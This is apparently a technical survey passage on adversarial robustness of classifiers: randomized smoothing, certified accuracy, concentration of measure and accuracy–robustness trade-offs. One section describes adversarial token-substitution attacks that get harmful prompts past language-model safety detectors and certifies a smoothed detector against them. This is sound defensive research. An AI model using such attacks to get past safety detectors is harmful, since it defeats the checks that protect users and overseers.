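Smoothing can also reduce robustness. The earlier classifier, which is right within a distance of 5.71 from x and wrong beyond it, is 99% accurate in this noise. Its smoothed version changes its answer once x moves by about 1.4, rather than 5.71, and has a certified radius of only 0.23.

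A certificate also doesn't show that the answer is right. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a model that is confidently wrong about an image can be certified to stay wrong throughout a neighbourhood of that image. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with at least a given certified radius.

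### The price of a larger radius

For a given p_A, doubling σ doubles the radius. But more noise hides more of the image, so p_A falls. Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off on 500 ImageNet images:

| ℓ2 radius | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Best σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

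A perturbation of length 1.0 could change 100 pixels by 25 levels each on a 255-level scale. Ford and colleagues consider ImageNet changes of length below 5 almost invisible, so even a guarantee of radius 3 leaves out many of them.

The theorem holds for any base classifier f, but the radius is useful only if f is accurate on noisy images. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their networks on images with the same amount of noise. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues found in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet drops sharply without such training. Another solution is to remove the noise before classification. The theorem still applies, because the denoiser and the classifier together count as f. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) put an existing diffusion model, a type of image generator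 trained to remove noise, in front of an existing classifier.

Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all N noisy copies get the same label, the lower bound on p_A at 99.9% confidence is only 0.001^(1/N). This limits the radius to 3.2σ for 10,000 copies, 3.8σ for 100,000 and 4.3σ for a million. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds, and *RRISE* (2026) gives the time for 50,000 images as over 1,500 GPU-hours.

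Prediction without a certificate takes much less computation. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds per image but abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can also force it to abstain with a perturbation slightly shorter than R, which brings the vote close to a tie.

Lin and colleagues cut the computation needed for certification by nearly a factor of ten by replacing most of the sampling with a linear approximation of part of the network near the image. Their radius is only as reliable as that approximation, because overestimating p_A can produce a false certificate.

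### Results since 2019

Better handling of noise has raised certified accuracy considerably. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner et al., 2025) trains a network to represent an image similarly at different noise levels, so that it needs no separate denoiser. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour et al., 2025) keeps the diffusion denoiser but trains the classifier on its most misleading outputs. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet.

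| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% | – |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

The two sets of results from 2025 are hard to compare. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 images, so their figures have a standard error of four to five points, while Lei and colleagues tested 500. The papers also report different figures for the 2022 diffusion method at radius 1.0, 54% and 41.4%. Lei and colleagues ran it with a classifier they chose themselves. The gap between these figures is as large as the gap between the two new methods, so the set-up may account for much of the apparent advantage.

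The main alternative is to build a network from layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1, which gives a certificate that holds with certainty and takes a single pass to compute. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach to two billion parameters and certified 22.4% of ImageNet images at radius 1.0, with 41.0% accuracy without attack. Smoothing therefore remains well ahead on ImageNet at this radius. The two approaches are closer on CIFAR-10. With extra synthetic training data, Hu and colleagues certified 68.6% of images at radius 0.28, with 92.7% accuracy without attack. With smoothing, Lei and colleagues certified 73.4% at the slightly smaller radius of 0.25, with 83.6% accuracy without attack.

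### Small changes to every pixel

Gaussian smoothing is much weaker against ℓ∞ attacks. Changing each of d coordinates by ε gives an ℓ2 length of ε√d, so a certified ℓ2 radius of R covers ℓ∞ changes only up to R/√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, a radius of 0.23 covers changes of about 1/255 per coordinate, compared with 8/255 in the usual attack. A standard ImageNet input has 150,528 coordinates, so covering 8/255 would take an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies got the same label, the noise would need a standard deviation σ of about 3.2, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1.

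Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that changing the shape of the noise doesn't stop the certifiable ℓ∞ radius from shrinking as 1/√d, as long as the noise is symmetric and independent across coordinates. Their proof considers a base classifier that depends only on the sum of the coordinates. Noise spreads this sum by about σ√d, but shifting every coordinate by ε moves it by εd. Shifting every coordinate by a few times σ/√d can therefore change the smoothed label. With two classes and p_A = 0.99, no such noise can certify an ℓ∞ radius above 7.1σ/√d, about three times what Gaussian noise achieves.

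Cohen and colleagues note that larger images remain recognisable under more noise, because neighbouring pixels show much the same thing. If σ can grow in proportion to √d, the ℓ∞ radius does not shrink as d grows. This argument applies only when the extra pixels come from higher resolution.

### Smoothing prompts to language models

The knapsack argument also works for text. Chen and colleagues replaced or masked random tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. They measured distance as the number of tokens an attacker substitutes, and smoothed a safety detector, a language model instructed to judge whether a prompt is harmful.

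They had a practical reason to seek a guarantee. Their strongest attack, which added 20 tokens to a harmful request, defeated nearly all the defences that didn't use randomness. Language models protected by random changes still refused 62–88% of the requests, but randomness makes a successful attack harder to find, so their true robustness may be much lower.

Suppose that the noise masks each token with probability β and the attacker substitutes k tokens. With probability βᵏ, the noise masks all the substituted positions, and the original and altered prompts become identical. In every other case, the worst possible detector could miss the altered prompt. If p is the detector's average score on noisy copies of the original, then

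score after attack ≥ p − (1 − βᵏ).

For β = 0.1 and k = 2, the right side is at most 0.01 even when p = 1, so a certificate requires the detector to flag prompts with very low scores. Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 0.000046, so the detector flags a prompt if about one in 22,000 of its noisy copies looks harmful. They chose this threshold using harmless prompts but did not independently estimate its false alarm rate. Raising the threshold to 0.1 reduced the average certified radius to zero.

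A detector based on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens on 50 harmful requests, using the low threshold, a million noisy copies per prompt and random replacement of tokens. That is close to the most we could expect from an accurate detector, because by the researchers' annotation, an attacker could change only 2.12 tokens on average before the request might lose its harmful meaning.

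The paper also considers attackers who add text to a request. A detector based on Llama-3-8B had an average radius of 6.41 substitutions within a region that included padding the researchers had added, but this does not cover added text of arbitrary length. Masking everything after the first ten tokens makes the radius infinite, but only because the detector then ignores the rest of the prompt.

These certificates cover only the detector's classification, so a language model could still give a harmful answer to a prompt that the detector misclassified from the start. The same mathematics could in principle certify that a model's answers are safe, but Chen and colleagues expect this to remain difficult in practice unless the method uses more information about the network than its average score.

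## How ordinary test error limits robustness

Smoothing turns accuracy on noisy inputs into a guarantee of robustness. Other theorems start from test error on undisturbed data and are more pessimistic. For some distributions, any classifier with even a small test error has errors close to almost every input. This holds however the classifier was trained, but only when the data are spread out over many dimensions.

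### Concentration of measure

If we take half of a sphere of radius 1 and add every point of the sphere within 0.1 of it, the enlarged half covers 55% of the surface in three dimensions and 98.7% in 500 dimensions. The squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically about 1/√500 ≈ 0.045 in size. Nearly every point therefore lies close to the equator, whichever direction we call north.

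This effect is known as concentration of measure. A distribution P is concentrated if every set with at least half of the probability lies close to nearly all the rest. The concentration function gives the largest share that such a set can leave out:

α(ε) = 1 − inf{P(S_ε) : P(S) ≥ 1/2},

where S_ε contains S and every point within ε of it. On the sphere in 500 dimensions, a half-sphere is the worst case, so α(0.1) is about 1.3%.

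Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, proved that if a classifier's test error μ is greater than α(ε), more than half of all inputs are within ε of an error. If this were false, the inputs more than ε away from every error would have probability at least 1/2. Together with all points within ε of them, they would have probability at least 1 − α(ε), which is more than 1 − μ. Since the errors have probability μ, this larger set would have to contain an error. That error would be within ε of one of the original inputs, which contradicts how they were chosen.

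If half of the inputs are within a distance ε of an error, then all but a fraction α(ε′) of them are within ε + ε′. For example, on the sphere in 500 dimensions, if the test error is 1.5%, more than half of the inputs are within 0.1 of an error and at least 98.7% are within 0.2.

### The concentric spheres experiment

The best-known study of this effect is *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), later retitled *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. It used artificial data, for which the true label of every input is known, to train networks to tell apart two concentric spheres with radii 1 and 1.3. Each example is a random point on one of the two spheres, chosen with equal probability, and its label is the sphere it came from. The task is easy in principle, because a classifier only has to compare the length of the input with 1.15.

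The first network in "Adversarial Spheres" had two hidden layers of 1,000 units and was trained on 50 million points from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. It made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. The paper then used PGD to search for errors, returning each step to the sphere where the search began. Any error found this way is a point the data distribution could have produced, so it shows that adversarial examples can lie on the data manifold.

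The mean distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error found was 0.18. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. At the lower dimension of d = 100, the mean distance to an error was about 0.7, and below 100 dimensions the search found no errors.

A simpler network shows how a model can be this accurate and still have errors. Its hidden units square their inputs, so it classifies a point by whether

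Σᵢ aᵢzᵢ² > 1,

where z is a rotated copy of the input and the numbers aᵢ depend on the learned weights. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid. The network is right everywhere on both spheres only if every aᵢ lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. With an unlimited supply of fresh examples, training reached such a solution. With a million examples, the network again made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its 500 coefficients were outside the permitted range. (The paper gives the number as both 325 and 394, and the estimated error rate as both 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹¹.)

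At a typical point on the inner sphere, each zᵢ² is around 1/500, so the sum is close to the average of the coefficients, and coefficients that are too large offset those that are too small. Errors appear only at unusual points far along an axis whose coefficient is badly fitted. In 2,000 dimensions, a classifier of this type could leave out 62% of the coordinates and still have an estimated error rate of 10⁻¹⁴.

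Ordinary training does not necessarily remove the remaining errors either. When Gilmer and colleagues started the quadratic network from a solution with no errors, further training lowered its average test loss but greatly raised its worst-case loss. After 1,000 steps, the search could find adversarial examples again.

### The limit on the sphere

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit on the average distance to the nearest error. Among all error sets of a given size on a sphere, the one furthest from the other points on average is a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. In many dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is approximately normal with standard deviation 1/√d. A cap with probability μ therefore consists of the points whose first coordinate is above −Φ⁻¹(μ)/√d. A typical point has a first coordinate near zero, so for any error set of that size

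typical distance to the nearest error ≲ −Φ⁻¹(μ)/√d.

This is the half-space formula for Gaussian noise with 1/√d in place of σ. For the inner sphere it gives the following limits:

| Error rate | Limit for d = 500 | Limit for d = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.1% | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 | 0.021 |

Lowering the error rate raises the limit, but very slowly. In 500 dimensions, cutting errors by a factor of 10,000, from 1% to one in a million, only doubles the permitted distance. Doubling it again would take an error rate of about 10⁻²¹. The theorem sets no limit for a classifier that makes no errors.

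Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks, using three designs and five training-set sizes, to see how close they came to the limit. They compared error rate with distance at several points during training, as long as they could still find errors among a million test points. All the networks were close to the limit, including one with eight layers and 29 million parameters. They could have become much more robust only by making fewer errors.

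The first network is a partial exception, because it was more fragile than its test error required. It made no errors on 10 million inner points, which implies with 95% confidence that its error rate was below about 3 in 10 million. For error rates that low, the largest distance the formula allows is at least 0.22. The measured distance was 0.18, and the true one may be shorter.

### Other assumptions about the data

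Few real datasets resemble spheres, but several researchers have proved similar results under broader assumptions. Some of these results do not depend on test error.

| Source | Assumption about the data | What the limit depends on | Does it apply to a perfect classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Each class is uniform on a sphere | Test error | No |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | The distribution is concentrated | Test error | No |
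| Dohmatob | Each class satisfies a transport inequality | Error rate on the class | No |
| Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi | A smooth generator produces the data from Gaussian variables | Share of inputs given each label | Yes |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Each class has bounded density on a sphere or cube | Density, and share of the space given the label | Yes |

Mahloujifar and colleagues' theorem covers many distributions, including a large group called normal Lévy families, for which α(ε) is at most k₁exp(−k₂ε²d) for fixed constants k₁ and k₂. In these families, any constant error rate puts most inputs within a distance proportional to 1/√d of an error. The theorem also covers inputs with independent coordinates when distance is the number of coordinates changed. If the 784 pixels of a digit were independent, a 1% error rate would mean that changing 65 pixels could produce an error for at least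 half of the images. But pixels in real digits are strongly correlated, so this figure does not apply to MNIST.

Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, replaces concentration with a condition on each class. Let P be the distribution of inputs in one class. For every other distribution Q, the condition requires

W₂(Q, P) ≤ σ√(2 KL(Q‖P)).

Here W₂ is the root-mean-square distance of the cheapest way to move the probability from P to Q, and KL is the relative entropy, a measure of how much the distributions differ. A Gaussian satisfies this if its standard deviation is at most σ in every direction. If the classifier's error rate on the class is μ, its accuracy on that class under attack falls rapidly once ε exceeds

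σ√(2 ln(1/μ)).

This more general result is also looser. For a sphere in 500 dimensions and a 1% error rate, it puts half the points within 0.19 of an error, compared with 0.10 from the cap argument.

Dohmatob also gives a version for ℓ∞ attacks in which the critical radius is smaller by a factor of √d. That version cannot be correct in general. Suppose the class is Gaussian and the errors are the points whose first coordinate is above 2.33σ. The error rate is then 1%, and a typical point must move about 2.33σ in that coordinate to become an error, however large d is.

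Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a function called a generator turns a list of independent Gaussian variables into an image. If the generator has Lipschitz constant L and no predicted label covers more than half of the images, the share of images whose predicted label changes within distance ε is at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−ε²/(2L²)).

At ε = 2L, at least 83% of images are within ε of a different prediction. With 100 Gaussian variables, and images scaled to have the same typical length as the list of variables, that length is about 10. If L = 1, most images are within about a fifth of their own length of a different prediction.

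This limit applies even to a perfect classifier, because it covers all changes of prediction, not just errors. When a perturbation changes a perfect classifier's prediction, the new label is correct for the new image, so a person would change their answer too. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi conclude that if people withstand small perturbations, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with very many variables.

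Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, consider images as points in a cube with coordinates between 0 and 1. Let U be the highest density of a class relative to the uniform distribution. If the classifier assigns that class to at most half of the cube, then the probability that a random member is misclassified or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε is at least

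1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

For a class spread evenly over half the cube, U = 2 and the probability is 99.9% at ε = 1, whatever the dimension. But if a class of CIFAR-10 images fills a smaller cube with sides of 1/2, then U = 2³⁰⁷², and the theorem guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 18.4, a third of the full cube's diagonal. Real classes probably fill much less of the cube than that. Shafahi and colleagues list high density as one way to avoid their limits, along with allowing the classifier to answer "don't know".

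### Low error permits robustness without producing it

The theorems based on test error give an upper limit on robustness, so a low error rate is necessary for high robustness but not sufficient. The earlier classifier that was wrong only on 50 tiny intervals had a test error of 0.005%, but every input was within 0.01 of an error. Tiny error regions scattered over a sphere would have the same effect.

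Robust classifiers for the two spheres do exist. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives a method that uses only distances between examples. In high dimensions, two random points on the inner sphere are about √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, while two on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart. If every pair of points within a distance slightly above √2 is connected, the inner points are linked together and the outer ones are isolated. A small perturbation does not change this pattern.

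A classifier with low test error can also be converted into a robust one, although it is the conversion that provides the robustness. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) analyses such a conversion for the two spheres. The new classifier reaches a chosen robust error, but at a smaller perturbation radius than the best possible classifier, and the gap grows as the chosen error gets lower.

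Adversarial training can improve robustness while making a model less accurate. Ford and colleagues point out that this does not contradict the theorems, which only set upper limits on robustness, if current classifiers are still far below those limits.

### Whether images are concentrated enough

Gilmer and colleagues tested whether their result could extend to MNIST by constructing error sets by hand, each a half-space positioned to contain a small share of the images. The half-space's direction matters because MNIST images, unlike points on a sphere, vary much more in some directions than in others.

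| Errors on MNIST | Error rate | Mean ℓ2 distance to an error |
|---|---|---|
| Half-space across the direction of greatest variation | 1% | 6.59 |
| Half-space across a direction of little variation | 0.01% | 0.084 |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| Adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues | 1.4% | 5.0 |

The first row shows that no theorem about MNIST can prove that errors must be closer than 6.59 on average at a 1% error rate, unless it also assumes something about the classifier. The ordinary network could therefore be about five times as robust without becoming more accurate. The second half-space makes a hundredth as many errors as the first, but they are almost 80 times closer. The adversarially trained network makes twice as many errors as the ordinary one, and they are almost four times as far away, although attacks may have overestimated both distances.

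CIFAR-10 shows a similar gap. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi trained a generator on its images and calculated that for at least a quarter of images, a perturbation of at most 10% of the image's norm must change the prediction. The corresponding perturbation was 0.02% for an ordinary network with a test error of 3.9%, and 0.2% for an adversarially trained network with a test error of 16%. Both were far below the 10% limit, though the less accurate network came closer. The limit depends on how well the generator imitates real images and on an estimate of its smoothness.

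Other researchers estimated concentration from the images themselves. They looked for the error set of a given probability that grows least when all points within ε of it are added. A classifier that is wrong exactly on this set has the lowest robust error that concentration allows. Nobody can search all possible sets, so *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) searches sets of limited complexity. Its estimates converge to the true value as the number of images and the permitted complexity grow together. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the best robust models usually had much higher robust error than the estimated minimum.

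For CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the best error set found by this method had a robust error of 18.1%. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) found a set with the same test error but a robust error of only 6.3%. Concentration therefore allows a robust accuracy of at least 93.7%, while the robust models covered by *VanillaBench* reach 27–64% at this radius. In all the settings in the 2021 paper, the limit was close to the clean accuracy, which is already an upper bound on robust accuracy, so concentration explains very little of the vulnerability of current image classifiers. But a classifier that achieves 93.7% may be impossible to learn in practice, because constructing it requires the true label of every image.

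*Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020), which uses a separate generator for each class, also finds a large gap between the theoretical limit on robustness and what the best robust classifiers achieve. The paper concludes that claims that adversarial examples are inevitable do not apply to real image distributions. But its numerical estimates come from generated images, so they are less direct evidence than estimates from the datasets.

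All these estimates allow the errors to be anywhere, but real classifiers tend to make mistakes on images with ambiguous labels. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) therefore considers only error sets whose images have sufficiently ambiguous labels. This lowered the estimated limit on robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 in every setting, including one where the limit from ordinary concentration was about 90%. The lower limit applies only to classifiers whose errors follow this pattern, so a classifier that makes different mistakes could be more robust.

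High dimension alone does not lower the limit on robustness either. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST images by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. This multiplies the ℓ2 distance between any two images by b, and they proved that it also multiplies the perturbation needed to fool every classifier by b. Ordinary networks still became easier to fool at higher resolution, which must be due to training and not the data. Adversarially trained networks followed the predicted scaling.

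Shafahi and colleagues also compared MNIST images enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 images, which have a similar number of coordinates (3,072). Networks for CIFAR-10 were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They suggest that this is partly because CIFAR-10 images are more varied and so have a lower maximum density. But CIFAR-10 is also harder to learn to classify, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

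### Concentration in random networks

Concentration can also make a network fragile when the data are not concentrated. In *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, Daniely (2025) fixes a single input and chooses the network's weights at random. The concentration comes from the set of all rotations in a high-dimensional space. As on the sphere, any large part of this set is close to almost all the rest.

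The proof is simplest for networks whose activation functions are odd, meaning that negating the input negates the output. Rotating the input has the same effect as rotating the first layer's weights the opposite way, and a rotation does not change the distribution of those weights. Because the network is odd, at least half of all rotations of the input give an output of zero or more, and at least half give an output of zero or less. By concentration, almost every rotation is close to one that changes the output's sign. A small rotation moves the input only a short distance, so an adversarial example is nearby.

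Daniely's theorem implies that, in at least 97% of random fully connected networks with 3,072 inputs, a perturbation of at most 22% of the input's length can change the label. For convolutional networks, this limit depends on the number of channels (the values stored at each position of the input). The theorem requires an even number of channels and is informative only when there are many, so it doesn't cover networks that take ordinary colour images, which have three. A second theorem covers the more common ReLU activation in networks of fixed depth, again with many channels.

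Both theorems prove that adversarial examples exist but give no method for finding them. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) similarly separates whether a failure is nearby from whether a particular attack can reach it. Daniely's argument also does not use true labels or test error, so we cannot conclude from it whether generalising better would make a trained network more robust.

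## Why accurate classifiers can remain fragile

Image classifiers could be far more robust at their present test error, so concentration of measure cannot be the main cause of their fragility. Researchers have proposed four other causes. The data may leave the classifier unconstrained in some directions, or accurate prediction may depend on features that an attacker can easily reverse. Training may also produce fragile networks even where robust ones exist, and networks may store features in a way that lets small disturbances add up.

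### Perturbations on and off the data manifold

The fragile planar classifier failed only at points off the line that contained its data. Stutz and colleagues investigated whether image networks fail in the same way. They assumed that real images lie on or near a data manifold, a low-dimensional surface in input space, and described this surface with a generator G that turns a short list of numbers z into an image. An ordinary attack changes the image directly. An on-manifold attack changes z instead, searching for

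max over ‖ζ‖ ≤ ρ of ℓ(f; G(z + ζ), y).

This search covers only images the generator can produce, such as the same letter with a slightly different slant. The result counts as an adversarial example only if its correct label is still y.

The attack requires a generator. Stutz and colleagues built one dataset by varying the position and shape of letters from computer fonts, so they knew its manifold exactly. For EMNIST (handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST and CelebA (photographs of faces), they trained generative models to approximate the manifolds.

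Ordinary adversarial examples left the data manifold. Adversarial examples also existed on the manifold, and more training data made these rarer as it lowered test error, but ordinary attacks continued to succeed. Training on adversarial examples from the manifold also improved generalisation, because they are realistic new images that the network misclassifies.

On-manifold robustness tracks generalisation because on-manifold adversarial examples are errors on inputs that the data distribution can produce, and test error measures such errors. Off-manifold examples have almost no probability under that distribution, so they have almost no effect on test error. In the planar example, both classifiers are correct everywhere on the line and so have no on-manifold adversarial examples at any radius, but one is far more fragile than the other off the line.

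Generalisation closely matches robustness to attacks that stay on the data manifold only if the manifold has few dimensions. On the 500-dimensional spheres, an attack that never left the sphere still found errors close to typical points, even when the network had made no errors on its test points. This is much less likely on a manifold defined by a generator with ten variables.

The first version of the paper concluded that ordinary robustness is independent of generalisation. The 2019 revision says only that they are "not necessarily contradicting goals". The weaker wording fits the evidence better. With a fixed architecture and training method, adding data improved test accuracy without reducing robustness. But changing the architecture or training method can affect both, so accuracy and robustness may well be correlated across different models.

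Attacks that stay on the data manifold can also fool a network. On real datasets, attacks confined to an estimated manifold can succeed more often than attacks pointing away from it, even against adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training mainly protects against off-manifold attacks.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* (Haldar et al., 2026) attributes fragility to training that stops before the classifier's weights converge in the off-manifold directions. In this account, the data vary only slightly in these directions, but that variation helps separate classes that overlap along the manifold. Gradient descent learns such directions slowly. For a linear model with squared loss, the time needed to learn the weight along a direction is inversely proportional to the variance of the data in that direction. If the standard deviation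 is a hundredth as large in one direction as in another, learning its weight takes 10,000 times as long. Noticeable gains in test accuracy may end long before then.

### Faint features that an attacker can reverse

In the planar example, the robust rule is as accurate as the fragile one, but Tsipras and colleagues constructed a distribution in which the most accurate classifiers have to be fragile. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ay and standard deviation 1, where a is small.

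A classifier that uses only x₁ has accuracy p, say 95%. Averaging the faint features does better. Their average has mean ay and standard deviation 1/√d, so its sign matches y with probability Φ(a√d). With d = 10,000 and a = 0.03, this is Φ(3), or 99.87%, although the sign of a single faint feature matches y only 51% of the time.

Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to ε = 2a, which is 0.06 in this example. Shifting each faint feature by 2a against the label changes its mean from ay to −ay, and the average then predicts the label correctly only 0.13% of the time. The attacker can't reverse x₁, because that would require a change of more than 1.

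A cleverer combination of the features does not escape the problem. Let A be a classifier's error rate on examples whose strong feature is right, and B its error rate on examples whose strong feature is wrong. Its test error is

μ = pA + (1 − p)B.

If the attacker reverses the faint features, an example whose strong feature is right looks exactly like an undisturbed example of the opposite class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier labels the attacked example correctly only if it would mislabel the undisturbed one, which happens at rate B. In the same way, it is right on attacked examples with a wrong strong feature at rate A. This gives

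robust accuracy ≤ pB + (1 − p)A ≤ pμ/(1 − p),

where the last step uses p ≥ 1/2. The table shows the resulting limit on robust accuracy.

| Test accuracy | p = 0.90 | p = 0.95 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 45% | 95% | no limit |
| 99% | 9% | 19% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 0.9% | 1.9% | 9.9% |

This limit tightens as test error falls, unlike the limits from concentration, which loosen. When p = 0.95, each percentage point of accuracy gained above 95% lowers the limit on robust accuracy by 19 points. More data cannot remove the limit, because it applies to every classifier, including the most accurate one possible.

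Tsipras and colleagues also proved that ordinary training produces the fragile classifier in this setting. If a is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975, a linear support vector machine that minimises the expected loss has more than 99% accuracy on undisturbed inputs and less than 1% under attack. Minimising the worst-case loss instead gives a classifier that uses only x₁ and has accuracy p in both cases. A faint feature with weight w adds a|w| to the score of the right label on average, but the attacker can subtract ε|w|, so under attack any feature weaker than ε lowers that score on average.

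The proposed mechanism predicts that a robust linear model should ignore every feature whose correlation with the label is below a threshold. Tsipras and colleagues tested this on linear classifiers that distinguish the digits 5 and 7 in MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a threshold. They then trained an ordinary classifier on only the most strongly correlated pixels. It was more robust than the adversarially trained one, and adding weaker pixels raised its accuracy but lowered its robustness. The experiment directly supports the mechanism for this simple task.

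In deep networks, the evidence for a trade-off is that clean accuracy falls with adversarial training. The next table gives results for ℓ∞ attacks, with the same ε in training and testing. The ordinary networks scored 99.31% on clean MNIST images and 92.20% on clean CIFAR-10 images.

| Dataset and ε | Adversarially trained, clean images | Adversarially trained, under attack | Ordinary network, under attack |
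|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.36% | 95.05% | 29.45% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.37% | 89.92% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 0.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 0.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 0.00% |

Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy more as ε increased, though there was no reduction on MNIST at the smaller radius. Using clean images for half of each batch did not eliminate the loss. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this mix raised clean accuracy to 84.72% but reduced accuracy under attack to 37.56%. When the training set was small, adversarial training sometimes raised clean accuracy, especially on MNIST, probably because the perturbed images acted as extra data. This advantage disappeared as the training set grew.

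*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) reports a similar trade-off among 18 ImageNet classifiers. On one of its fitted curves, the ℓ∞ perturbation needed to fool a model is about two-thirds smaller at 80% accuracy than at 60%. The paper suggests that a model must be sensitive to small differences to distinguish similar classes, such as dog breeds. But these classifiers differ in architecture, so the curve does not show how robustness would change if more data made one of them more accurate.

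### Whether real images force a trade-off

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued that real image classes do not overlap in the way the Tsipras model requires. They call a distribution r-separated if any two possible examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. Every such distribution has a classifier that is perfectly accurate and withstands every perturbation smaller than r.

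The classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class, measuring distance to the closest point that class can produce. An unperturbed input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other class. A perturbation smaller than r leaves the input less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so its label cannot change.

Yang and colleagues measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes in four datasets. These include SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into broader ones.

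| Dataset | Closest pair within the training set | Closest test and training images | Usual attack radius ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |

These figures leave out a handful of duplicated or very noisy images. Every distance is more than 2ε, so there can be a classifier that correctly labels all these images and every point within ε of them. In the Tsipras model, by contrast, the classes overlap completely, because the strong feature sometimes disagrees with the label and the other features are normally distributed, so they can take any value.

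Yang and colleagues also object that the theorem requires ε to be at least 2a, which is enough to swap the two classes' averages. A smaller attack can indeed largely remove the trade-off. With d = 10,000, a = 0.03 and ε = 0.01, the average of the faint features would still have the right sign 97.7% of the time under attack.

The measured distances are weaker evidence than they seem, because a finite sample can look separated even when the underlying classes overlap. Suppose we draw 25,000 examples of each class from the Tsipras model with d = 10,000 and a = 0.03. Any two examples differ by random noise in each of 10,000 faint features, and the ℓ∞ distance between them is the largest of these differences. Even the closest pair from opposite classes would be about 4.4 apart, more than 70 times the attack radius of 0.06. This sample is widely separated by Yang and colleagues' test, although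 no classifier for the distribution is both highly accurate and robust. Photographs contain much less independent noise, but the example shows that separation in a sample does not by itself establish separation in the distribution. Yang and colleagues accept that their result covers the whole distribution only if the sampled images represent it well.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) cites human vision as proof that image classification can be both accurate and robust, since people label the datasets and small perturbations don't affect them. Tsipras and colleagues had already countered that machines outperform people on some benchmarks, possibly by using brittle features that people ignore. On that view, human vision proves that robust classifiers can reach human accuracy, but the last few points of benchmark accuracy may still depend on fragile features.

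Even if a robust classifier exists, a learning algorithm may be unable to find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* shows this with a family of distributions in which the sign of the last coordinate always gives the label, so a simple linear classifier has perfect test accuracy. The label is also a function of the other d − 1 coordinates, which form a corner of a hypercube, and a classifier that computed this function would be perfectly robust. But the function can be any assignment of labels to corners, so the labels of some corners can't be used to predict the rest, and with d = 31 there are about a billion corners.

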